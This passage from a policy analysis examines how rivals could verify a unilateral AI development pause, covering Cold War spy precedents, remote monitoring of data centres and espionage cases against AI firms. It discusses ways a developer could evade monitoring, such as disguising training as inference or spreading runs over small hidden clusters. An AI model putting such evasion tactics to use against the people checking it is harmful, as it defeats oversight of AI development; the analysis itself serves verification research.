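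The Warsaw Pact had well-placed agents too. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003) says that East German spies obtained NATO's real war plans, which were essentially defensive, but that East German and Soviet leaders read them as a cover for a first strike. The accurate documents did not reassure these leaders because they had already decided what NATO wanted.

One of those spies, Rainer Rupp, who worked at NATO headquarters under the code name Topas, told The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world* that he had reassured East Berlin that no attack was planned. The magazine credits his message with making the Soviets call off an offensive. Rupp was certainly in a position to know, but if Miles is right, there was no offensive to call off, and a convicted spy has an obvious interest in claiming that he prevented a war. His claim is still one of the few published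 examples of an agent telling a frightened government that its rival was not about to attack.

### Why there are so few success stories

When an agent convinces a government that its rival is keeping a promise, the success is likely to remain secret, because the government has no reason to announce it and the agent may still be in place. A failure on the scale of Iraq, by contrast, brings public inquiries that can demand secret files, and defectors can publish memoirs. The public record therefore can't show whether such successes have been common or rare.

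Governments also withhold records long after the agents have retired. The Washington Post reported in 2025, 42 years after the Able Archer exercise, that the State Department had removed 15 pages on it, including Perroots's memorandum, from a published official history. The record also omits cheating that was never discovered. The cases above therefore can't be used to calculate how often human sources are right. They can show only what is possible, such as a large secret programme surviving for many years or a fabricator misleading several governments.

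These cases also suggest why cheating is easier to prove than restraint. Pasechnik needed to know about only one part of the Soviet programme to show that the promise was false. An honest scientist who had seen only permitted work could have vouched for a single institute, while forbidden work went on at dozens of other sites. Reassuring a rival requires sources in most of the places where cheating could happen, or inspectors who can go there. In several of the cases, the people receiving the evidence also had to be willing to change their minds.

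Sources were most useful when others could check what they said. Analysts re-examined their photographs of Sverdlovsk after hearing émigrés' rumours, and inspectors exposed the Niger forgeries by comparing them with public records. The Germans refused to let American officers interrogate Curveball, which should have counted heavily against relying on him, however detailed his story was.

AI may make such checks harder. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal in March, Mulligan (2026) warns that fabricators can now use language models to invent plausible reports and forge documents and photographs to support them. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, nevertheless expects intelligence from human sources to become more valuable. He argues that good technical collection will be cheap and widely available, and that governments may flood communications with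 fake messages, so an agent who knows which calls were real could help analysts make sense of what they intercept. He adds that only people may be able to supply some information, including the contents of isolated computers and the intentions of foreign leaders.

This is an argument about the future by someone who used to recruit agents, and he offers little evidence from past operations. Gordievsky's reports support him on intentions, while the Soviet biological programme and Saddam's deceived generals show how few insiders may know what a leader has decided. During an AI pause, an engineer could tell a foreign service that no large training run is under way today, but whether one begins next month may depend on a few executives and officials, who may not have decided yet.

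## Technical studies: what outsiders can see of an AI pause

An intelligence service with no source on a developer's staff can still photograph the developer's buildings, estimate its chip count and track its spending. Several research groups have studied how far such evidence could help verify a limit on AI. Most of them were designing treaties, so they assumed the watched country would give inspectors some access. A rival checking a unilateral pause has no right of access and can use only methods that need no consent.

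### Signs that need no consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, drawn from the literature on AI and arms control and from informal interviews with experts. Three require a country to let inspectors into its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. Two require chipmakers to build tracking or reporting into their chips. A country can use the other five without permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues call all five "national technical means", although in arms control that phrase usually covers only a state's own sensors.

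They focused on detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, and left forbidden uses of finished models to later research. The table shows how the five methods, along with hiring and publications, bear on the claims a state can make about a pause. It omits a halt to releases, which anyone can check.

| Sign | Claims it bears on | Innocent activity that looks the same | What it misses |
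|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | No large training run | Serving customers; ordinary cloud computing; other industry that gives off heat | What the chips are computing; small or hidden sites |
| Power use | No large training run | Serving customers; other heavy users of electricity | Clusters of a few megawatts; the purpose of the computing |
| Chip shipments | No large training run, by limiting its possible size | Buying chips to serve customers | Domestic or smuggled chips; chips rented abroad |
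| Money flows | No large training run; weakly, no capability research | Payments under old contracts; purchases for other uses | How a developer divides its computing between training, research and customers |
| Hiring and publications | No capability research | Safety research; commercial secrecy; normal staff turnover | Work by existing staff or by AI models |
| Insider reports | All of them, depending on the insider's job | Permitted work that the insider misunderstands | Projects the insider does not know about |

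Power use looks like the most direct of these signs, since the electricity reaching a site limits how much its chips can compute. Economists have used electricity figures to question China's reported growth. But Wasil and colleagues call the method "unproven in practice" for data centres and expect detailed figures to be hard to obtain.

Chip shipments limit what a country can train at home. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a public database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are. But a developer can rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research organisation, cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Someone who counted only the chips in China would have missed that training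 run.

A developer's spending can show how fast it is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the number of chips OpenAI uses from the company's power figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It adds that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts. A company with such contracts would have to keep paying during a genuine pause, so its spending might not fall.

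Outsiders know less about Chinese spending. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that the biggest tenant of China's data centres files no American annual report, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Public accounts would therefore probably help Beijing check an American pause more than they would help Washington check a Chinese one.

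There is less research on hiring and publications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips. It suggests tracking them to confirm that they have not joined a secret project. A drop in publications can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a lack of publications would now be weak evidence of a secret project. A developer that really paused might also hire more people, as Anthropic did when it put more staff on security and monitoring.

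### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without access to the site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They concluded that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

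Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern buildings, which have few cooling towers and are therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the computers in four finished buildings in the other zones could draw up to 286 megawatts (MW), based on the type, size and number of cooling units there.

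They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between a satellite's recordings of different colours. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, puts their power at 170 MW. This is well below 286 MW because the fourth building had not opened and Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks hold equipment.

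Satellites can't photograph the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred their numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after Huawei sold them. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an Nvidia H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the site had between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

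The conclusion that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2 holds despite this uncertainty. But the top of the range is almost four times the bottom, so outsiders using this method would not notice if several thousand chips went missing. The result also doesn't show whether the site is training models. Huawei's documents describe its servers as suitable for both training and inference, and moving fans are consistent with either.

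Epoch AI's record is more useful as a warning of growth. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, about 20 months later. A government that watched such sites would usually know about a large new one long before it opened. Epoch AI used only seven high-resolution images, two of them taken almost nine months apart. A state with its own satellites could photograph the site far more often, but the extra images would not show what the chips were doing.

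### How small a forbidden site could be

A developer that wanted to break its promise might avoid its biggest and best-known building. Scher and Thiergart considered a distributed training run, in which twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would work together on one model. Google had already trained Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network. Even if spreading out a run made it 30% more expensive, Scher and Thiergart thought a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

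Each cluster would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24,000 MW of data-centre capacity in China at over 1,000 facilities. One cluster would be 0.025% of that total. They also found that published estimates of the total differed by a factor of 15.

The size of the site a cheat would need depends on the limit it wanted to break. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take at that rate, ignoring losses from linking distant sites.

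| Cluster | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 0.02 MW | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s, at twenty sites | 120 MW | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

A single easily hidden cluster could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a few days, so it makes sense that the treaty exempts only clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. A pause that covered only runs above 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to check from a distance, because a cheat would need either a great many chips or a very long time, but it would also allow much more development.

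Any threshold becomes harder to police as technology improves. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the power needed to train an equally capable model in the same time by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A run that needs 120 MW today would need about 5 MW in two years if both trends continue and the developer has the latest chips.

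Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than twenty factories make the relevant chips, while more than 80% of the power used by data centres goes to work unrelated to AI. But tracking is much easier with the cooperation of the factories and their governments. Without it, a rival has to estimate how many chips exist and subtract those it can find, and a small error in the total is enough to hide a cluster. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If that figure were 10% too low, the missing chips could make up about fourteen clusters, each as powerful as 5,000 H100s.

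### Training or serving customers

A rival that found every chip would still not know which were training models and which were serving customers. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study warns that a determined state might be able to train models on them too.

Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic, and they differ mainly in how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different batches of data and must keep exchanging the resulting corrections to the model's weights. To answer customers, a developer can divide the same chips into groups of a few dozen or a few hundred, which have little need to communicate with one another. During inference, the chips first process a customer's request, which takes a lot of computation, and then produce the answer piece by piece, which depends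 more on how fast they can read from memory. Power use therefore tends to vary differently than during training.

Researchers have identified what computers are doing from their power use or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government trying to deceive them. An operator could make training look like inference by running it less efficiently, perhaps at an extra cost of about 20%. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more robust method, in which an inspector reads the code while recording the site's normal power and network patterns, and monitors later check for departures from those patterns. But the operator would have to show the inspector its code, which a rival checking a unilateral pause can't demand.

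Most of these differences can't be seen from orbit. A thermal image might show how much heat a building gives off, but not how its chips exchange data. An operator could also train a model on only part of a site. If Horinger's operator moved 5% of its computing from customers to training, the total heat would barely change. Under the same assumptions as in the table above, the site could still pass 10²⁴ operations in about four days and 10²⁵, about the size of the largest runs in 2024, in just over five weeks.

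An honest developer faces the opposite problem, because outsiders may not see that it has stopped. IFP reports that leading companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve the public. A real pause would free much of this capacity, and most developers would want to use it to earn money. IFP proposes that a policy of pacing should shift resources from the most dangerous research to new applications, wider use of existing models and safety research. The data centres would stay as busy as before, and an analyst who expected a real pause to leave them idle would wrongly suspect cheating.

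A busy data centre is therefore about equally likely whether the pause is genuine or false. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, seeing one should hardly change a rival's estimate of whether the pause is genuine.

Switching the chips off would be much more convincing. Scher and Thiergart think others could confirm a complete shutdown from the power a site draws, together with knowledge of its backup generators, or perhaps from thermal images. This is the easiest kind of pause for outsiders to verify, but it is also one of the least likely to last, because it would stop valuable and sometimes critical services. They therefore suggest it for emergencies or short transitions.

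### Research and withheld models

Capability research often consists of small experiments that use only part of a known data centre. They need no new building and may look much like the tests a company runs to keep its existing products working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the main design for verification, deliberately excludes most of them. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that monitoring would not intrude on smaller work. That limit is sensible for a treaty about large models, but smaller experiments alone could break a promise to stop research.

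Internal use of a withheld model is even harder to see from outside, because the model can run on chips that already serve customers. Wasil and colleagues understandably left inference for later research, but it may now be the activity that matters most.

Automated research makes a pause harder to see from outside because it turns capability research into a form of inference. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. Models that can do such safety work might also improve capabilities.

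IFP says the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted fully automated AI research by 2028. With automation, fewer people would need to know about forbidden research. A project that once needed a hundred researchers might need only a few to supervise the models. The company would have less reason to recruit, and fewer people could warn anyone, which would weaken two of the most direct signs of research.

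Faster research would also shrink the training runs that outsiders need to find. If automation doubled the rate of progress, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could be trained within a limit of 10²⁴ in about one year instead of two. By then, a developer could train a much better model while still keeping a promise about large training runs.

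Chip counts would still be useful. Research by thousands of copies of a model needs a lot of computing power, so the number of chips a country has limits how many copies it can run. An estimate like the one for Horinger could therefore give a rough upper limit on a rival's automated research, but a developer that already had the chips could do a great deal within that limit.

### How much depends on consent

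These studies are less encouraging for a rival acting alone than they can seem. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but they assume strong political will and some participation by the watched countries. They also say most of their methods need years of development. Wider access can make up for some of the missing technology, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code does not need a special chip to report on it. A state checking a rival's unilateral pause lacks that access and does not yet have the technology either.

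Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They concluded that nobody could verify rules on what data centres compute if the rules began today, but that this should be possible after about five years of serious effort. Their solution requires cooperation, including special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. They think satellite images and intelligence operations can show the broad shape of a country's investment in chips and power, but are of limited use for learning what its chips compute.

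Mauricio Baker, who also wrote the review of nuclear verification discussed earlier, led a study whose authors were mostly at RAND. In its framework, a country declares how it uses large amounts of computing power. Others then have to check that the declarations are true, that the country has accounted for all the activity at known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. Satellites and chip counts help mostly with the search for hidden sites. A country that pauses unilaterally may make no detailed declaration, leaving others nothing specific to compare with the evidence.

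Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips from outside, such as sensors or taps on the network between them. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They write that only national intelligence may be feasible unilaterally, but that it is more adversarial, harder for third parties to check and of "unclear effectiveness". They treat satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements to the six layers.

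Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers among the methods a country can use without its rival's consent, since it can offer protection and money to anyone who comes forward. As evidence that rewards can work, they cite an American programme that paid $83 million to informants who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But those informants were reporting to their own country's regulator and had its legal protection. An engineer who told a foreign government about a secret AI project might go to prison. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by the state, though the strongest protection would need that state's agreement.

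These studies all assess what should work, and none tested its methods on a developer trying to fake a pause. The four also should not count as separate confirmations, because they share contributors. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both it and the RAND study, and Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions. This overlap doesn't make their conclusions wrong, and the limits of outside observation follow fairly directly from how the chips work.

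### The case for unilateral monitoring

IFP's August 2026 report responded to the call by employees of frontier developers for a way to slow automated AI research. One of its 23 recommendations was that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring" to learn where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it.

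IFP gave two reasons. Agreed verification can cover only the data centres inspectors know about, so each side needs confidence that the other has no large hidden ones. Rapid progress might also force governments or companies to make a deal before the verification technology is ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to judge whether the other side was complying. IFP compared this with American efforts to track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

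IFP suggested using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and intelligence about the chip supply chain. Images and supply-chain accounting could help to locate the computing power, as the Horinger study did with public material. Finding out how a rival uses that computing power is much harder, and IFP did not estimate how often intelligence agencies would be right. Harack and colleagues' conclusion suggests that remote sensors would help little here, so agencies would have to rely mostly on intercepted communications and human sources.

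The recommendation makes sense even for a government that doubts how much the agencies could learn. A reliable map of large data centres would take years to build and would be useful with or without a pause. If a later agreement provided for inspectors, they could start with a list of places to visit. But a government that treated the map as proof of what its rival was doing could make the same mistake that American analysts made about the tanker trucks in Iraq.

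IFP also recommended contests to test verification technology. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. Similar contests for outside observers could measure how often satellite images and power estimates reveal cheating and how often they raise false alarms. These measured rates could replace the invented ones in the earlier worked example.

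### What inside evidence would add

A developer's internal records could reveal much that outsiders can't learn by observing its buildings. Logs of what ran on the chips would show whether a job was training a model or running one. Copies of a model saved during training would show how far the run had gone. Lists of experiments and computing budgets would show whether capability research had continued under another name, and records of a withheld model's work would show whether it was helping to design its successor.

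Staff could explain what the records meant. An experiment that improves a model's reasoning might be intended to make it safer, more capable or both, and its author would know why the company had approved it. Baker and colleagues think that staff could provide evidence on every part of their framework, but that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A developer would risk exposure if a secret training run needed hundreds of engineers, but a few trusted people supervising automated research might keep quiet for a long time.

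Inside evidence can also mislead. Wasil and colleagues warn that whistleblowers may be biased or badly informed, that operators can doctor logs, and that developers can change or hide software much faster than hardware. A genuine log from one data centre is also no evidence of what happens at another. The best check would compare records with something outside the developer's control. For example, if the logs accounted for only half the computing that a site's power use implied, the rest would need an explanation. This comparison would be rough, because chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, which can make them do about 50% more work than the declared job seems to need.

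Records detailed enough to prove a pause may also reveal how to build the model. Scher and Thiergart note that code contains some of a developer's most sensitive information, and that a government might one day guard it as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A log that lists only the type and size of each job would reveal much less, but a suspicious rival would want to see the code and saved models behind it, and the saved models contain the weights.

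## Reported espionage: what states have sought from AI developers

A spy who copied a developer's experiment logs might want to build the same model, or only to learn whether the developer had stopped. Most publicly known cases look like attempts to get the technology, though in a few the target would have suited either purpose. None of the main cases shows a state spying to check whether a rival had paused.

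| Case | What someone sought | Link to a state | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, from 2022 | Designs for AI chips and the systems that run them | A jury found he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state | Acquisition |
| Intruder in OpenAI's staff messages, 2023 | Conversations about AI design | None known | Unclear |
| Copying the abilities of American models, 2026 | The models' answers | Companies based in China; nobody has publicly shown state direction | Acquisition |
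| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Executives' conversations | Suspected, unproved | Unclear |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | Access to American AI chips | Suspicion about one executive, which others doubt | Acquisition |
| American intrusion at Huawei, reported in 2014 | Source code and emails | Leaked American documents | Knowledge of Huawei's ties to the army, and a way into its customers' networks |

### Thefts of technology

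The Google case has the strongest evidence. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

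Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The jury did not have to find that Chinese intelligence had recruited or instructed him, so the verdict does not establish that he was working for it.

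It is fairly clear that Ding took Google's chip designs to use the technology rather than to monitor Google's work. The designs show how to build a data centre like Google's, but they reveal almost nothing about whether Google is training a model this month. Ding had also founded an AI company in China, where he could have used what he took.

American officials complain more often about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. This can transfer some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memorandum about industrial-scale campaigns to extract American frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blames China in its headline, but reports that Kratsios described foreign entities located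 mainly in China. He also said the resulting models lacked the full capabilities of the originals.

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency repeated the accusation and named China-based AI companies as the culprits (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A company can distill a rival's models for its own profit, so the fact that it is based in China is weak evidence that the government ordered it to. Distillation would also be a poor way to check a pause, because it works only on models that outsiders can use.

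Former officials described the same motive to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if he were China's Ministry of State Security, he would be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had lagged far behind after years of concentrating on terrorism. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) described the appeal of spying as a chance to close a technological gap without paying for the research.

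The witnesses were arguing for more resources to protect AI companies, and the article reports no new case of spying on one. They would also have had little reason to discuss a pause, since employees of frontier developers did not publish "Pacing the Frontier" until a week later.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign states. This is a sensible precaution, but a Chinese analyst who already suspects that these companies work with American intelligence may see the hires as confirmation.

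### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company and a Saudi national, on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) noted that the criminal complaint did not explain how he might have wanted to use any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

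Alfozan faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), and his trial is due to start in January.

The case for a Saudi link rests on his contacts and travel plans. Prosecutors said he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife and son to fly home, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked their flight after a cancellation. His lawyer replied that the member of the military was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem. These facts would fit either an engineer working for Saudi Arabia or one considering a job there.

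Prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, according to a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk, then granted bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

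The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was continuing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They may still bring further charges, but nobody has yet shown that any state was involved.

For verifying a pause, the room where the recorder was hidden matters more than the suspect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans, dealings with government and unpublished information about OpenAI's technical progress. A competitor could use such conversations to copy OpenAI's methods, and an investor could use them to make money. A government that wanted to know whether OpenAI had really stopped work on a model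 would have few better places to listen, even if the person who planted the recorder had never thought about a pause.

An earlier incident at OpenAI raises the same difficulty. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had broken into the company's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Staff discussions contain both technical ideas and news about what the company is doing, so it is unclear from the target which the intruder wanted.

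Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, told CNBC on 16 October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and that the recorder case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with American AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). More than five weeks later, Judge Tse said that the government had no spy story. Clayton may have seen secret evidence, but none had appeared in court by the bail hearing.

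He also had a policy to promote. He had taken charge of AI policy at the White House earlier that month, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and he said the arrest showed why the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. His warning is therefore weak evidence of what the engineer wanted, though it is good evidence of what the administration fears.

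### The Megaspeed leaks

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on American technology controls, referred to a month of "intelligence leaks, scandal, and power struggle". The leaks it describes did not expose one government's secret assessment of another's AI.

One reported case concerned a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, who then resigned, and an executive at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. American officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed had supplied Chinese customers with American computing power. Rhodium Group calls the Megaspeed executive a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, but adds that Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise President Trump on technology, cast doubt on the espionage claim. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

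Even if the suspicion is correct, the aim appears to have been access to chips. Someone close to Nvidia's leadership might also learn which American developers were ordering more chips, which could help a rival estimate how much training they could do. But Rhodium Group reports no evidence that anyone sought this information for China.

The affair shows that the United States was trying to find out how much computing power Chinese companies had, and through whom they were getting it, so that it could enforce its export controls. It would need much of the same information to check a Chinese pause on large training runs.

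### What governments want to know about each other's AI

American officials say openly that they want better intelligence on Chinese AI. Clayton, Trump's intelligence nominee, argued in July that the intelligence agencies must sharpen their focus on China's economic challenge and on AI, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). The agencies had already made AI a major theme of their annual public threat report in March, including its use in combat and its effect on economic competition, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These statements show that American agencies assess foreign AI, but not how much of their evidence comes from spying or how good it is.

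The Institute for Progress cited a more specific White House claim about Moonshot AI's training run in Thailand. A government checking an AI pause would want such details about a suspicious run. It might not need spies to get them, because cloud companies keep records of their customers.

An older American operation came closer to checking a promise. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, then mainly a maker of telecommunications equipment and now China's leading designer of AI chips. One aim was to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese army, which the company denied. Another was to spy on Huawei's foreign customers through its products. The NSA took source code for purposes other than manufacturing Huawei's equipment.

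In that operation, an intelligence agency broke into a rival's technology company partly to test what the company said about itself. The case also shows how quickly such an operation can acquire a second purpose. But it had nothing to do with AI, and Huawei's denial was not a treaty promise.

Chinese officials have worried about losing both commercial secrets and information about the country's AI progress. In December 2024 China's national cyber-emergency centre accused American intelligence of stealing commercial secrets from a materials research institute and a large technology company. A few months later The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. A state needs such information to verify a rival's pause, but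 in early 2025 there was no pause to verify, and China probably feared helping a competitor.

### Inferring a motive from a theft

Stolen material is only a rough guide to a spy's motive. The theft of model weights or chip designs usually suggests that a state wanted the technology itself, because both are expensive to create and useful to own. Training schedules, computing budgets and records of executives' meetings are more ambiguous. A rival could learn from a schedule that the next large training run has been cancelled, or how its competitor plans to build a better model.

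A spy who steals a planning document may be more likely to want the technology than to be checking a pause, even though the theft fits both motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four out of five spies inside AI developers want the technology and one wants to check a pause, and that the checker is twice as likely as each of the others to steal a planning document. On average, the four would together steal twice as many of these documents as the checker, so someone who steals one is twice as likely to want the technology. A developer that has paused will probably assume that any spy it catches wants the technology, and with odds like these it will usually be right.

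A spy's later actions are often better evidence of motive. Ding, for example, founded a company that could use the designs he stole, so he probably did not take them to reassure anyone. A spy who had access to the weights but copied only the training schedule would more plausibly be checking on a pause. The complaint in the OpenAI recording case does not describe any use of the recordings, so evidence of later actions is missing there.

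The United States and China have tried once before to restrict spying according to its purpose. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Spying to verify an AI pause would therefore fall outside the ban, but so, arguably, would stealing model weights for an army. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Each government could call the other's intrusions commercial and its own a matter of security, and an outsider could not tell who was right without knowing the intent behind them.

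### Why no public case has appeared

One reason is that there has been little to check. Anthropic did not describe its own limits until 30 November 2026, and they are partial. Far less time has passed since then than Ding's case took to become public. Prosecutors said he began copying files in May 2022 and indicted him 22 months later, in March 2024.

Prosecutions also mostly reveal operations that failed, and a government whose spy has confirmed a rival's pause has the same reasons to keep quiet as Cold War governments had.

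American law probably also makes theft overrepresented in the public record. Prosecutors have well-tested charges for someone who takes valuable technical files, and they can show the files to a jury. An employee who only tells a foreign official that no training run is under way may take no files. Prosecutors might charge that person with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, but they would have to discover the conversation and prove that a foreign government directed or controlled the employee.

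The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no such spying has happened. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that some state is already spying to check an AI pause, and that such an operation would have a 5% chance of becoming public within a year. After a year of silence, the analyst's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 49%:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

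The lack of public reports gives just as little reason to raise the estimate. The idea that intelligence services would want to check a rival's pause is based on their interests and on Cold War precedent, and the published AI cases neither confirm nor refute it.

Better evidence would have to come from the spies' instructions. Historians know which signs of nuclear attack the KGB looked for in the RYAN operation because Oleg Gordievsky copied its orders and later published them. Similar orders to collect information on training runs, computing budgets and the use of unreleased models would show that a foreign service wanted to know what a developer was doing. To show that it wanted only to check a pause, the orders would also have to tell agents not to steal the model weights.

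## Would tolerated monitoring reduce the incentive to steal weights?

A rival may spy on a developer that has paused partly because it fears that the pause is false, though a developer that catches the spy will probably assume that the spy came for its technology. If fear is part of the motive, the developer might protect its model weights better by letting the rival see more of what the developer is doing. Whether tolerated monitoring would reduce theft depends on how much of the motive for theft is fear.

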